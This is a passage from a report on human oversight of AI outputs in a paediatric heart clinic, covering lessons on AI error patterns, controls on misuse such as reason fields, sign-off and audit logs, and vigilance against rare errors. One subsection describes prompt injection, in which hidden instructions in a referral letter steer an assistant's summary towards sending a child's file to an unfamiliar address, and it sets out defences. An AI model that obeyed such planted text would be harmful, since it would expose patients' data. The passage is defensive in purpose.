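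Operators cannot use those last three figures directly, because they do not yet know whether the photograph contains a light. A card is more useful if it breaks accuracy down by something they can see, such as the AI's answer. About half the photographs in this dataset contained a light, so the card's figures imply that the AI was wrong about 26% of the time when it reported no light and about 17% of the time when it reported one.

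After the card came one lesson for each region:

1. The participant judged a case from the region and could use the AI's answer.
2. The participant learned whether their own answer and the AI's were right.
3. The participant learned that the case belonged to a larger group, and saw the group's description, the recommendation, the accuracy of people and of the AI on it, and a gallery of further examples.

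A second experiment used exam questions. One of its lessons covered the group of questions about marketing. The AI got 92% of them right and people got 40%, so the recommendation was to rely on the AI. At the end, participants repeated every lesson whose case they had answered wrongly.

### A gain on photographs and none on exam questions

The second experiment used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-3.5, a long-superseded model. Everyone who worked with the AI read the card, and some participants in each experiment also saw IntegrAI's recommendation beside each case during the test.

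| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI and card | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| ... plus lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| ... plus recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| ... plus lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on the photographs by 5.4 percentage points (the paper's introduction says 5.2). Each group had only about 50 people, so the true gain could be roughly 2 to 9 points.

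The descriptions may not have caused the improvement. Another group judged cases from an older search algorithm and received feedback but saw no descriptions. It scored 80.4%, close enough to 82.6% that the difference could be chance. One of IntegrAI's descriptions, which began "various outdoor scenes during the daytime or nighttime" and mentioned cars and traffic lights, would fit a large share of the photographs. Participants may have learned mainly from seeing the AI fail during practice, as the students in the control-room experiments did.

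Lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Recommendations without lessons seem to have done harm. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower than with the card alone, and people took about six seconds longer per question. After correction for the number of comparisons, the drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but nothing suggests a benefit. On the photographs, people who had both lessons and recommendations took the AI's answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% after lessons alone, and were about as accurate as the AI. Adding a live "use the label" message in a clinic may lead physicians to simply follow the software.

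Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result on exam questions. People knew far less than GPT-3.5, so they had little to contribute where it was weak. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some explanations included a note that the question could not be answered as written, which already warned people to be careful.

### Why the exam lessons seemed to fail

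Stringham and colleagues went back through the method's stages to find where it had failed. They first ruled out a lack of teachable patterns in GPT-3.5's errors on these questions. When they grouped the questions by exam subject, all five mathematics subjects had error ratios above 0.5, as did two health subjects, which contained 36.7% of the errors on health questions.

They then tested whether automatic methods could find patterns known to exist. A language model scored each generated description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match) against the true pattern, and its scores agreed closely with a person's. A description scoring 4 was usually detailed enough to teach, while one scoring 3 often left out something important. For example, if the true pattern was errors in multiplying and dividing fractions, the description might mention only fractions in word problems.

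The simplest method worked best. The researchers gave GPT-4o all the wrong cases and asked what the cases had in common. This method's average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the questions and the model that made the errors, while IntegrAI never averaged above 3.25. The scores reward a method for finding true patterns but do not penalise it for adding false ones, so even the simple method's output needs checking before anyone teaches it.

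Finally, Stringham and colleagues questioned the test Mozannar and colleagues had used, which measured whether people answered correctly with the AI's help. Someone may learn that GPT-3.5 is bad at global statistics but still get the answer wrong because they don't know the statistic. Stringham and colleagues instead measured whether people could anticipate when the AI would fail. Twenty people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, took lessons based on IntegrAI's original descriptions, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large relative to the differences between people.

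The average conceals some lessons that backfired:

| Type of question | Right about the AI before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| No lesson applies | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Vague descriptions of an AI's strengths and weaknesses can lead people to trust or distrust it on the wrong questions. One lesson taught that the AI did well on sociology. Participants seem to have counted moral scenarios as sociology, because they predicted failure on them 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. But GPT-3.5 got only 44% of moral scenarios right, according to the card that Mozannar and colleagues had used. Another lesson, that the AI was weak at mathematics, apparently made people distrust correct answers on statistics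 and machine learning.

The study is small, and its participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. In an earlier pilot, many online workers misunderstood the task. No comparison group judged the questions twice without lessons, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Participants could recognise that no lesson applied only after they had seen the lessons, which inflates the gain further. Anticipating failures is only a step towards catching them, so catching them needs to be tested separately.

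### What better models leave to teach

Stringham and colleagues also compared models on 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each one required. With the cutoff at 0.5, GPT-3.5 had five teachable groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model that is now also old, had one, which covered 11.2%. People would have less to learn about the better model, but what they learned would prepare them for a smaller share of its errors.

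A fixed cutoff explains part of this, since fewer groups reach an error rate of one in three as a model improves. Lowering the cutoff brings back more groups but changes what operators should be taught. If 10% of the outputs in a group are wrong, an operator who ignores the AI there discards nine right answers for every error. Asking operators to check those outputs may still be worthwhile, as it is for flagged labels.

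Newer methods search harder for the remaining errors. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new test questions. Some cover unexplored topics, and others slightly vary questions the tested model has already failed. It uses only questions whose answers it can verify. It groups failures by topic and by how the model went wrong, then describes each group by contrasting failures at its edge with similar questions the model got right.

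Across 12 models, those with lower error rates had fewer groups of failures. In newer generations of the GPT and Mistral models, the groups became fewer and tighter, and some narrowed to specialist topics such as hyperfine splitting, a tiny difference between energy levels in atoms. Few offices would benefit from teaching operators about failures on such topics. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure, 32% to 51% of failures fitted no group.

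*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions, most of which people find easy. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A model that failed one question in a family failed the other three only slightly more often than chance would predict, which suggests that errors mostly did not follow narrow patterns. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failed question. When a model had to answer a whole family correctly on repeated attempts, about half of the shortfall came from questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. A description of such a question would not help an operator tell which attempts had failed.

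A broad pattern did remain, as about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Operators can be taught to check anything a model has counted in a picture, a short lesson that still applies to current models. However, the researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the 73% does not describe errors in ordinary work.

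Without lessons, operators may check whatever they would find difficult themselves, which Kelly and colleagues found would often mislead them. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. *SciPredict* (2026) found the opposite for predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, where models were more accurate on the predictions that experts rated as easier and more feasible. Experts' sense of difficulty may be a better guide within their own field than on puzzles chosen because models fail at them. A clinic can test this for its own software by having cardiologists rate the difficulty of 200 old recordings and comparing their ratings with the software's errors.

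People can work with an AI even if its errors don't resemble human ones. Anthis and colleagues point out that calculators are very unlike people, yet people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect. They suggest testing how easily people learn different error patterns. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had already run experiments on this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), and found that people's understanding of when an AI errs depends on how simple the conditions for its errors are, how random the errors are, and how many features each case has. By these measures, the errors of current language models are hard to learn, since much of the remaining error is scattered and varies from one attempt to the next.

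Lessons about the form errors take may stay useful longer than lessons about the topics on which they occur. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the 2024 answers in their conversations with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the mix of eight failure types seemed stable. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sorted about 7,000 errors by 83 models into 17 categories according to what had gone wrong. The second most common category, after faulty logic, was leaving out something the task required. For a physician who reads summaries of children's notes, this suggests checking each summary for omissions, although it doesn't show which summaries to distrust.

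Software can also act on a pattern without anyone having to remember it. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples a model's outputs, uses an outside check to identify the bad ones, groups them, and has another model write a filter for each group. The filters steer the first model away from similar errors as it writes. This suits errors that a program can recognise, but a physician is still needed to catch a soft murmur that the software has missed.

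### Choosing lessons for the clinic

Suppose the clinic has 2,000 past recordings with echocardiograms, and the software mislabelled 100 of them. A search might turn up these groups, some of which overlap:

| Group | Recordings | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants with fast heart rates | 60 | 24 | 24% | 0.67 | Teaches physicians to disregard the label, since age and heart rate are on the screen |
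| Soft murmurs | 50 | 35 | 35% | 2.33 | Uses the recordings to teach listening |
| Recordings under 12 seconds | 200 | 30 | 30% | 0.18 | Has the software ask for a longer recording |
| Heart on the right side of the chest | 8 | 4 | 4% | 1.00 | Adds a reminder to those patients' files |

Soft murmurs have the best figures of any failure pattern, but a warning about them is useless because a physician who knows that there is a soft murmur has already caught the error. A guideline has to describe something that operators can recognise before they know the right answer.

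The clinic should also confirm each pattern on recordings that it did not use in the search. Suppose the software's errors followed no pattern and affected 5% of recordings, and the clinic compared 40 groups of 25 recordings. At least one group would have about a 75% chance of containing four or more errors, which is over three times the average rate. A language model could produce a convincing description of that group too. Searching half the recordings and checking the results on the other half would expose most of these chance patterns. The lessons, like the practice recordings, need rechecking after each software update.

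The clinic should also test the wording. It could give two physicians the draft description, "infants with fast heart rates", and the details of 20 patients, including some who almost fit, such as a two-year-old with a fast heart rate. It would then ask each physician which patients the description fits. If they disagree, the clinic should replace the description with one that gives an age and a number of beats per minute.

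## Making misuse visible where outputs are used

A physician who knows that the software is weak on infants with fast heart rates can reject a wrong label, but this knowledge doesn't help her notice when someone misuses a correct one. The operator may be the one misusing the output, and then has little reason to report it. The harm also often happens away from the screen where the output first appears. The clinic's screen may show that the developer tested the software only on patients aged 21 or under, but when a clerk copies "abnormal" into a letter, the letter omits that limit. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a similar problem called "uncertainty laundering", in which someone turns a weakly supported output into a polished document that no longer shows the doubt.

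Some misuse is unintentional. For example, a physician may record a 70-year-old without knowing the age limit, and a clear notice may be enough to prevent this. A notice won't stop deliberate misuse, such as a colleague looking up a neighbour's child or a client buying labels to set prices, so the clinic also needs obstacles and records.

| Measure | Effect on honest use outside the intended use | Effect on deliberate misuse |
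|---|---|---|
| Intended use stated beside the output | Shows the user the limit | Removes the excuse of not knowing |
| Label and expiry date on exported results | Informs people who never saw the screen | Little, since the user can delete them |
| Check that the input fits | Withholds the output or warns the user | Some, unless the user enters false details |
| Purpose field | Prompts the user to notice a mismatch | Leaves a statement that an auditor can test |
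| Reason in the user's own words | Makes the user apply the rule to this case | Makes a false account harder to write |
| Second person's sign-off | Catches misunderstandings | Blocks the use, unless the second person signs without looking |
| Log review | Finds misunderstandings that many staff share | Finds unusual patterns, usually after the event |

An output can also go wrong because an outsider hid instructions in a document the AI reads. The operator then has to deal with a manipulated output even though they didn't misuse the AI.

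### Keeping the limits with the output

*Clinical cognition in the age of cardiovascular AI* (Krieger, 2026) recommends that an output specify which actions may reasonably follow from it and which should not. The heart-sound software could display "Use this label to help decide whether to order an echocardiogram. Do not use it to clear a child for sport." No trial supports this recommendation. Users would probably come to ignore a notice on every label, as they do disclaimers, so the clinic could show the second sentence only when somebody prints or exports a label.

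Developers often leave such limits out of the place where they would matter. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of instruction files for AI research agents. The library's general description rules out clinical decision-making for whole areas, but a manual check confirmed an explicit limit in only 10 of the 163 files that agents load. One of the better files has the agent mark its clinical reports as drafts not for clinical use.

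The clinic could attach a similar mark to every exported label:

> This label comes from software and is not a physician's finding. It is for deciding whether to order an echocardiogram. It was recorded on 1 December 2026 and should not be used after 1 June 2027. Its reference number is 4471.

The expiry date matters because a child's heart can change, and the reference number lets the clinic withdraw the label later. This information is still lost if a clerk retypes the result. If the clinic exports a link to the label instead of a copy, it can correct the linked page and see who opens it, although a recipient can take a screenshot. None of the trials described here tested expiry dates on AI outputs or labels that travel with them.

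Software can sometimes check the input before it produces an output, for example by withholding a label when the patient is over 21. Less obvious mismatches need the distance signals described earlier. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the EU AI Act into questions for makers of recruitment tools. One question is how an employer will learn that a CV comes from outside the group on which the developer tested the system.

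A chatbot needs to recognise requests that fall outside its intended use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant built to answer questions about configuring a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to choose a treatment, even a correct answer could break professional or regulatory rules. The paper recommends that the assistant refuse or redirect such requests, and that developers test whether it does.

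People who keep running into a limit may have a legitimate need. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that organisations review "off-label" uses and document their decisions. If physicians repeatedly try to record older patients, the clinic may need software tested on that group. A quick way to request it gives physicians less reason to enter a false age.

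### Asking for a purpose and a reason

Users state what the output is for in a purpose field, and why the particular case qualifies in a reason field. American police have used such a field on a large scale. Flock Safety's roadside cameras record passing vehicles and their number plates, and the company's software prompts officers to enter a reason or case number when they search the records.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, analysed millions of these searches (EFF, 2026). School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether pupils lived in the district, which made up over half of all their searches. Other agencies gave background checks on job applicants as the reason, and 26 agencies searched because of noise complaints. The reason field prevented none of these searches and made them visible only after outsiders obtained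 and read the logs.

Buford's school officials defended the searches as a way to catch residency fraud. Without a written list of permitted purposes, an auditor who reads "residency verification" can object to the search but cannot show that it broke a rule. The entries can also mislead. When EFF asked about a search marked "Employment Background", the police chief in Davidson, North Carolina, said it concerned a possible breach of a protective order and that the investigator had worded the entry badly.

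Many entries contain almost no information. The news site Wisconsin Examiner counted nearly 20,000 searches in which officers gave only the word "investigation" as the reason. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, points out that nothing in the system ensures the reasons are accurate or meaningful.

The FBI has better data on what happens when an organisation demands more. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the FBI search the communications of foreigners abroad that intelligence agencies collect without a warrant. Each search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and searches about Americans face extra rules. The problem is similar to misuse of AI outputs, because a database search can return accurate information to someone who had no proper reason to look.

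The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how the reason field changed for searches about Americans:

- From 2019, staff could choose a ready-made reason from a list.
- From autumn 2021, they had to write the facts that justified the search before they could see its results.
- From September 2023, they had to write them before running the search, because some staff had found ways to read results without ever entering a reason.

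The share of searches reviewed by Justice Department lawyers that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year from April 2024. The FBI also changed its training, approvals, discipline and default settings, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the reason field. The inspector general thinks the field probably helped by making people work through the legal standard before searching. The field also gave auditors something to check.

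The default setting may have mattered as much. Until 2021, an ordinary FBI search included the Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. Once users had to opt in, most accidental searches stopped. A clinic could likewise leave the software's label out of referral letters unless the physician chooses to include it.

A trial in medicine gives stronger causal evidence. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 primary care practices with 371 clinicians. All the clinicians received brief teaching about unnecessary tests and treatment in older patients. In half the practices, an alert also appeared when a clinician ordered one of two tests that guidelines discourage. The alert described the possible harms and asked for a reason, which appeared in the patient's chart under "Testing Justification".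 If the clinician wrote nothing, the chart showed "No justification given".

Over 18 months, the alerts reduced prostate cancer blood tests by 8.7 per 100 eligible men a year (95% interval 7.1 to 10.2), compared with teaching alone. Unspecified urine tests fell by 5.5 per 100 eligible women (3.6 to 7.0). Most of the difference in prostate tests came from an increase in the comparison practices, as testing stayed almost level in practices with alerts. Some of the fall in unspecified urine tests may reflect better record-keeping, because a test no longer counted as unspecified once a clinician had recorded a relevant symptom.

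The alerts combined warnings about harm, statements about good practice and the request for a reason, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the request. Alerts about overtreating diabetes, which did not ask for a reason, had a much smaller effect (1.4 per 100), but they concerned stopping a drug rather than skipping a test, which could also explain the difference. Pressure against one mistake can also cause the opposite one. Poorly controlled blood sugar became slightly more common among patients who had previously been overtreated for diabetes.

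The prompts may also need to stay on. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), the effect on prostate tests did not last through the year after the alerts ended, although the effect on urine tests did.

In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians who cancelled a doubtful prescription did not have to write anything, so following the guideline was the quickest way to dismiss the prompt. A clinic could copy this design. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend similar written-reason fields for high-stakes AI, completed "in the human operator's own words", but do not test them. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* (2026) is a protocol, with no results yet, for a trial that would come closer to testing them. The trial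 combines a machine-learning estimate of overdose risk with a request for a written reason when clinicians prescribe opioids to high-risk patients.

### Getting a second person to sign

The FBI also requires a lawyer's approval for some searches, including batches, in which one action runs many searches. Reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021 to batches. After September 2023, when lawyers had to approve every batch, reviewers found two searches in batches that failed the legal standard. Staff also ran far fewer batches (5 in spring 2025, compared with 51 in spring 2022), so there were fewer opportunities for error.

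Since April 2024, staff have also needed approval for individual searches about Americans. In the following year, reviewers examined 9,089 of these searches and found 68 that failed the legal standard. Thirty-seven of the failures contained typing errors, and 13 were broader than the lawyer had approved. A clinic can avoid such mistakes by having its software run the approved request directly, so that nobody has to retype it.

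The evidence for second checks is weaker in hospitals, where two nurses often have to verify a medicine before giving it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review that found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Of the review's three good-quality studies, one found an association with fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses did the check.

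In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020; conclusions reprinted on the website IVTeam), Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. Nurses nearly always did the required second check, but rarely did it independently. When the first nurse "primed" the second by sharing information about the dose, two nurses did no better than one. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

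The FBI's lawyers may have done better because they answered a separate question. A second nurse often confirms an answer that a colleague has just supplied, while the lawyer reads a written justification and compares it with a legal standard. Nobody has compared the two arrangements directly. When someone asks to export labels, the clinic could send the approver the stated purpose and the written list of intended uses, and ask them to name the entry that covers the request, or to refuse if they can't find one.

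### Reading the access logs

Logs deter misuse only if somebody reads them and responds. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 medical staff at a large hospital who had opened patients' records without permission or a role in their care. That night, 219 of them received an email saying that they had opened a record with no known work purpose and that this was a privacy violation. Over the seven-month study, 4 of these 219 (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no email.

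The hospital postponed all discipline until the study ended, so punishment does not explain the difference. The paper describes choosing the recipients at random but calls the trial nonrandomised, and one author worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. Some warned staff may have asked a colleague to look instead. Even so, the difference is very large for such a cheap measure.

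In the clinic, a reviewer might look for:

- someone who opens many labels but never the recordings;
- an account that exports far more labels than others in the same job;
- repeated views of a child whom the viewer is not treating;
- the same reason pasted into dozens of requests.

None of these proves misuse, since an auditor might legitimately open 200 labels in a day. The first response should be to ask the person promptly about the activity.

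Logs also have to cover every route to the output. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, describes an FBI "filtering" tool that let staff search Section 702 data without recorded reasons, approvals or audits. Justice Department overseers learned of it in August 2024, and it remained in use until early 2025. The FBI's good compliance figures therefore leave out the searches that staff made with this tool. A clinic could make the same mistake by logging its main screen but not the spreadsheet that a manager downloads each month.

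### When hostile text steers the output

Kasneci and Kasneci explain that AI systems do not reliably distinguish instructions from the material they process. An outsider can therefore change what a system produces by placing instructions in an email, web page or document. For example, a physician might ask the clinic's AI assistant to summarise a child's referral letter, and the summary might end by recommending that the physician send the child's whole file to an unfamiliar address.

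An operator may notice that the answer departs from the question, urges haste or secrecy, or proposes a payment, link or transfer of data that nobody requested. The operator should then:

1. Take no action on the output, and stop any task that the assistant is still carrying out.
2. Read the original document without the assistant. Asking the assistant whether somebody has manipulated it proves little, because its answer may be steered too.
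3. Keep the document and the output, and report both to the security team.
4. Confirm any requested payment or transfer through a phone number or address already on file.

The operator will often see nothing odd, for example if the summary omits an abnormal result. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend placing authorisation outside the model. Low-risk actions could run automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. They propose this design but do not test it.

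### Stopping, withdrawing and reporting

Krieger argues that a hospital should decide before deployment who receives each output, who must acknowledge it, when to escalate, and when to pause the system. In the clinic, any physician should be able to hold a single label or export without asking permission. A named cardiologist, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should be able to suspend the software for everyone. Physicians would then listen and order echocardiograms without the software, which they can do only if the clinic has kept enough appointments free.

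Withdrawing an output is harder than holding it, because the clinic has to reach everyone who received it. In Baltimore County, the cancelled gun alert went to fifteen people, and the principal overlooked the cancellation. If each of fifteen people has a 90% chance of noticing a message, and their chances are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one misses it. The clinic can reduce that risk in several ways:

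- Use the reference number to list every recipient, and ask each one who else has the output.
- Mark the original as withdrawn, so that anyone who opens the link sees the notice first.
- State the action in the first line ("Do not use label 4471. Do not change this child's treatment because of it").
- Require a reply, and telephone anyone who has not answered by a set time, starting with people who could act on the output soonest.

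Staff also need to be able to report honest mistakes without expecting punishment. The FBI's procedures separate negligence from intentional or reckless conduct. Of more than 800 matters decided between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI found negligence in six and referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Most of the others involved slips such as typing errors. FBI employees still talked about "FISA jail", and the FBI's lawyers had to explain that a simple mistake would not lead to punishment. The clinic should therefore promise fair treatment and also publish anonymous summaries of reports and what it changed in response.

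The clinic shouldn't rely on people to report themselves. In the year after April 2024, FBI field offices reported four improper searches about Americans, while reviewers found 127. FBI staff knew that reviewers would read every such search, so they may have seen little need to report. The clinic also needs a separate way for staff to report suspected deliberate misuse to someone outside their line of management. In the Birmingham case, people inside the force knew about the AI search before the chief constable corrected the record.

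### What the measures cost

If the clinic produces 1,000 labels a week, writing a one-minute reason for each would take staff almost 17 hours. If they export 20 labels a week, requiring a reason only for exports would take 20 minutes and would cover the point at which a label leaves the clinic's control. Sign-off can take much longer. Witnesses told the inspector general that approval for the FBI's most sensitive searches sometimes took weeks or months, so urgent requests need a faster route with a review afterwards.

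Controls can also discourage proper use. FBI and Justice Department officials worried that staff were skipping searches they should run, and some blamed "audit fatigue". The number of searches about Americans later rose from 5,518 to 7,413, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Staff may have become less hesitant, but some of the rise could be searches that the filtering tool had kept out of the earlier count.

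Box-ticking is harder to measure. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) discusses critics' concern that people who complete a checklist will assume they have met the requirement behind it. The clinic can read 20 written reasons a month and count how many would fit any patient. If most would, it should rewrite the question or ask it less often, because answers like "clinical need" take time to enter and give auditors nothing to check.

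Logs also put staff under surveillance. Prégent and Grinbaum note that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed 303 staff at a Taiwanese medical centre and found that those who thought punishment was more certain were more likely to say they intended to comply. The researchers recommended computer monitoring but advised keeping it to the minimum that regulations require. The clinic could log who opens and exports labels without recording keystrokes or the time spent on each patient. It should tell staff what it records, limit who can read the log and set a deletion date. It should also bar managers from using the log to rank physicians by speed, since that would fall outside the log's stated purpose.

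## Keeping operators alert when errors are rare

An auditor can find misuse in a log days later, but a physician has to notice a wrong label while the patient is waiting, perhaps after a week of correct labels. Operators often get worse at this over time. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a security vice-president at Amazon, says that people who repeatedly approve an AI system's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

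Brandwine gave no measurements. Psychologists have measured much of the problem, but mostly by comparing rare errors with common ones, not by following the same people over months.

### Why people miss rare targets

In a visual search experiment, people look at one display after another and say whether each contains a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in a bag. *Prevalence* is the share of displays that contain a target. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when prevalence is low, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. When they cut prevalence from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If people checking AI outputs behaved the same way, the share of errors they caught would fall from 93% to 70% as the system's error rate fell from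 50% to 1%.

Real screening is at the rare end of this range. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Experience does little to prevent the effect, since radiologists and airport screeners also show it.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other items did not change reliably, but their readiness to report a target fell sharply, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated that figure. The same shift in an operator would lower the catch rate and raise the keep rate.

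Some of this reluctance is reasonable. If a share *e* of labels is wrong, a physician who wants to minimise harm should reject a label when the evidence is more than

(1 − *e*)/*e* × (harm of a needless rejection ÷ harm of a missed error)

times as likely to arise with a wrong label as with a right one. With equal harms, this threshold is 19 when 5% of labels are wrong and 99 when 1% are. But if a missed murmur is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary echocardiogram, the thresholds are only 0.4 and 2, so even a slight suspicion justifies the scan. A clinic can tell physicians this directly, because they may otherwise adjust to how rare errors are without adjusting to how much harm they do.

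People may miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers could not assign mind wandering at random, so something else, such as fatigue, may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

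Several remedies have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was showing people bursts of displays in which targets were frequent and telling them whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. Later researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of a display they had not looked at, which did not help. Rewards may help more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did.

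None of these experiments involved checking an AI's answer. An AI label of "normal" might make the effect worse by giving a physician a reason to stop listening. But the effect might be smaller if physicians are more careful with a patient than students are with a letter T.

### When operators stop responding to flags

Flags raise the error rate among the outputs that operators check. In the earlier example, 2% of all outputs were wrong, but 14% of flagged ones were. Errors are still rare enough at that rate to make a useful flag look broken. A physician who receives 20 labels a week would see about two flags a week and a real error about once every three weeks. By chance alone, about one in five runs of ten flags would contain no errors.

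Brandwine compares this to an emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm but stops after enough false ones. Records of clinicians' behaviour suggest a more specific cause. A 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues analysed computer alerts and reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder during the same visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, and clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer reminders.

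This suggests that clinics should remove repetition before they blame staff for getting used to alerts. If a physician has already checked a recording, the software should not flag it again for the same reason. It should also combine several doubts about one recording into a single flag. Since individual physicians see few real errors, the clinic can report everyone's combined results, such as "Last month you checked 456 flagged labels and found 64 errors."

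### Placing known errors in live work

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports also show screeners fictional ones. Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the machine immediately shows that it was fictional. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take further training.

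Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether known targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. In another such block, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays that always contained a target, with one letter in 40 of them and the other in 10. The results below cover only the ordinary displays.

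| Target | Found without planted targets | Found with planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted seldom | 66.9% | 69.9% (could be chance) |

In an earlier experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and people became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment helps to explain why. Planted targets made people look first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted most often, but did not make them examine more of the display.

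A clinic that planted only false "normal" labels might therefore make physicians better at catching those but no better at catching recordings spoiled by noise. Similarly, Bahner and colleagues found that training students with missed alarms did not protect them against wrong diagnoses. The planted errors should cover each hazard on the clinic's list, with more for the hazards that matter most.

Evidence from working organisations is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted image projection, compared with airports that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the performance data are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which settings work best. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. This result doesn't show whether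 known cases would help a clinic that can afford only one reader.

Scattering seeded errors among real cases suits work that arrives in a queue, such as recordings that other clinics send for review, because a physician who has just examined a child will recognise another patient's recording as a test. Suppose 50 physicians each review 20 such recordings a week, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the clinic adds one seeded error per physician per week. The share of wrong labels would rise from 5% to 9.5%, and the extra recordings would take 100 minutes of staff time a week at two minutes each.

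This proportion is lower than in the experiments, where planted displays made up between a sixth and a quarter of the total, so the benefit may be smaller. But if the software's own error rate fell to 0.5%, the same 50 seeded errors would make wrong labels about ten times as common as they would be without seeding.

Physicians who see patients in person could instead review a short block of practice recordings during the day. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, a block of 50 displays, half with targets, helped about as much as scattering known targets through the work.

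The clinic should tell physicians immediately when a label was planted, especially if they missed it. People in the experiments improved even without feedback, but they never learned about the planted targets they had overlooked. Feedback on ordinary work, however, can make people even more reluctant to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found this effect when people learned the result after every display, probably because the results kept confirming that there was nothing to find. The clinic must still tell physicians promptly about real errors to protect patients, but it can report correct decisions in a monthly summary instead of after each one.

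**How to protect patients.** A seeded error must never reach a real decision, so the clinic needs safeguards that do not depend on the physician catching it:

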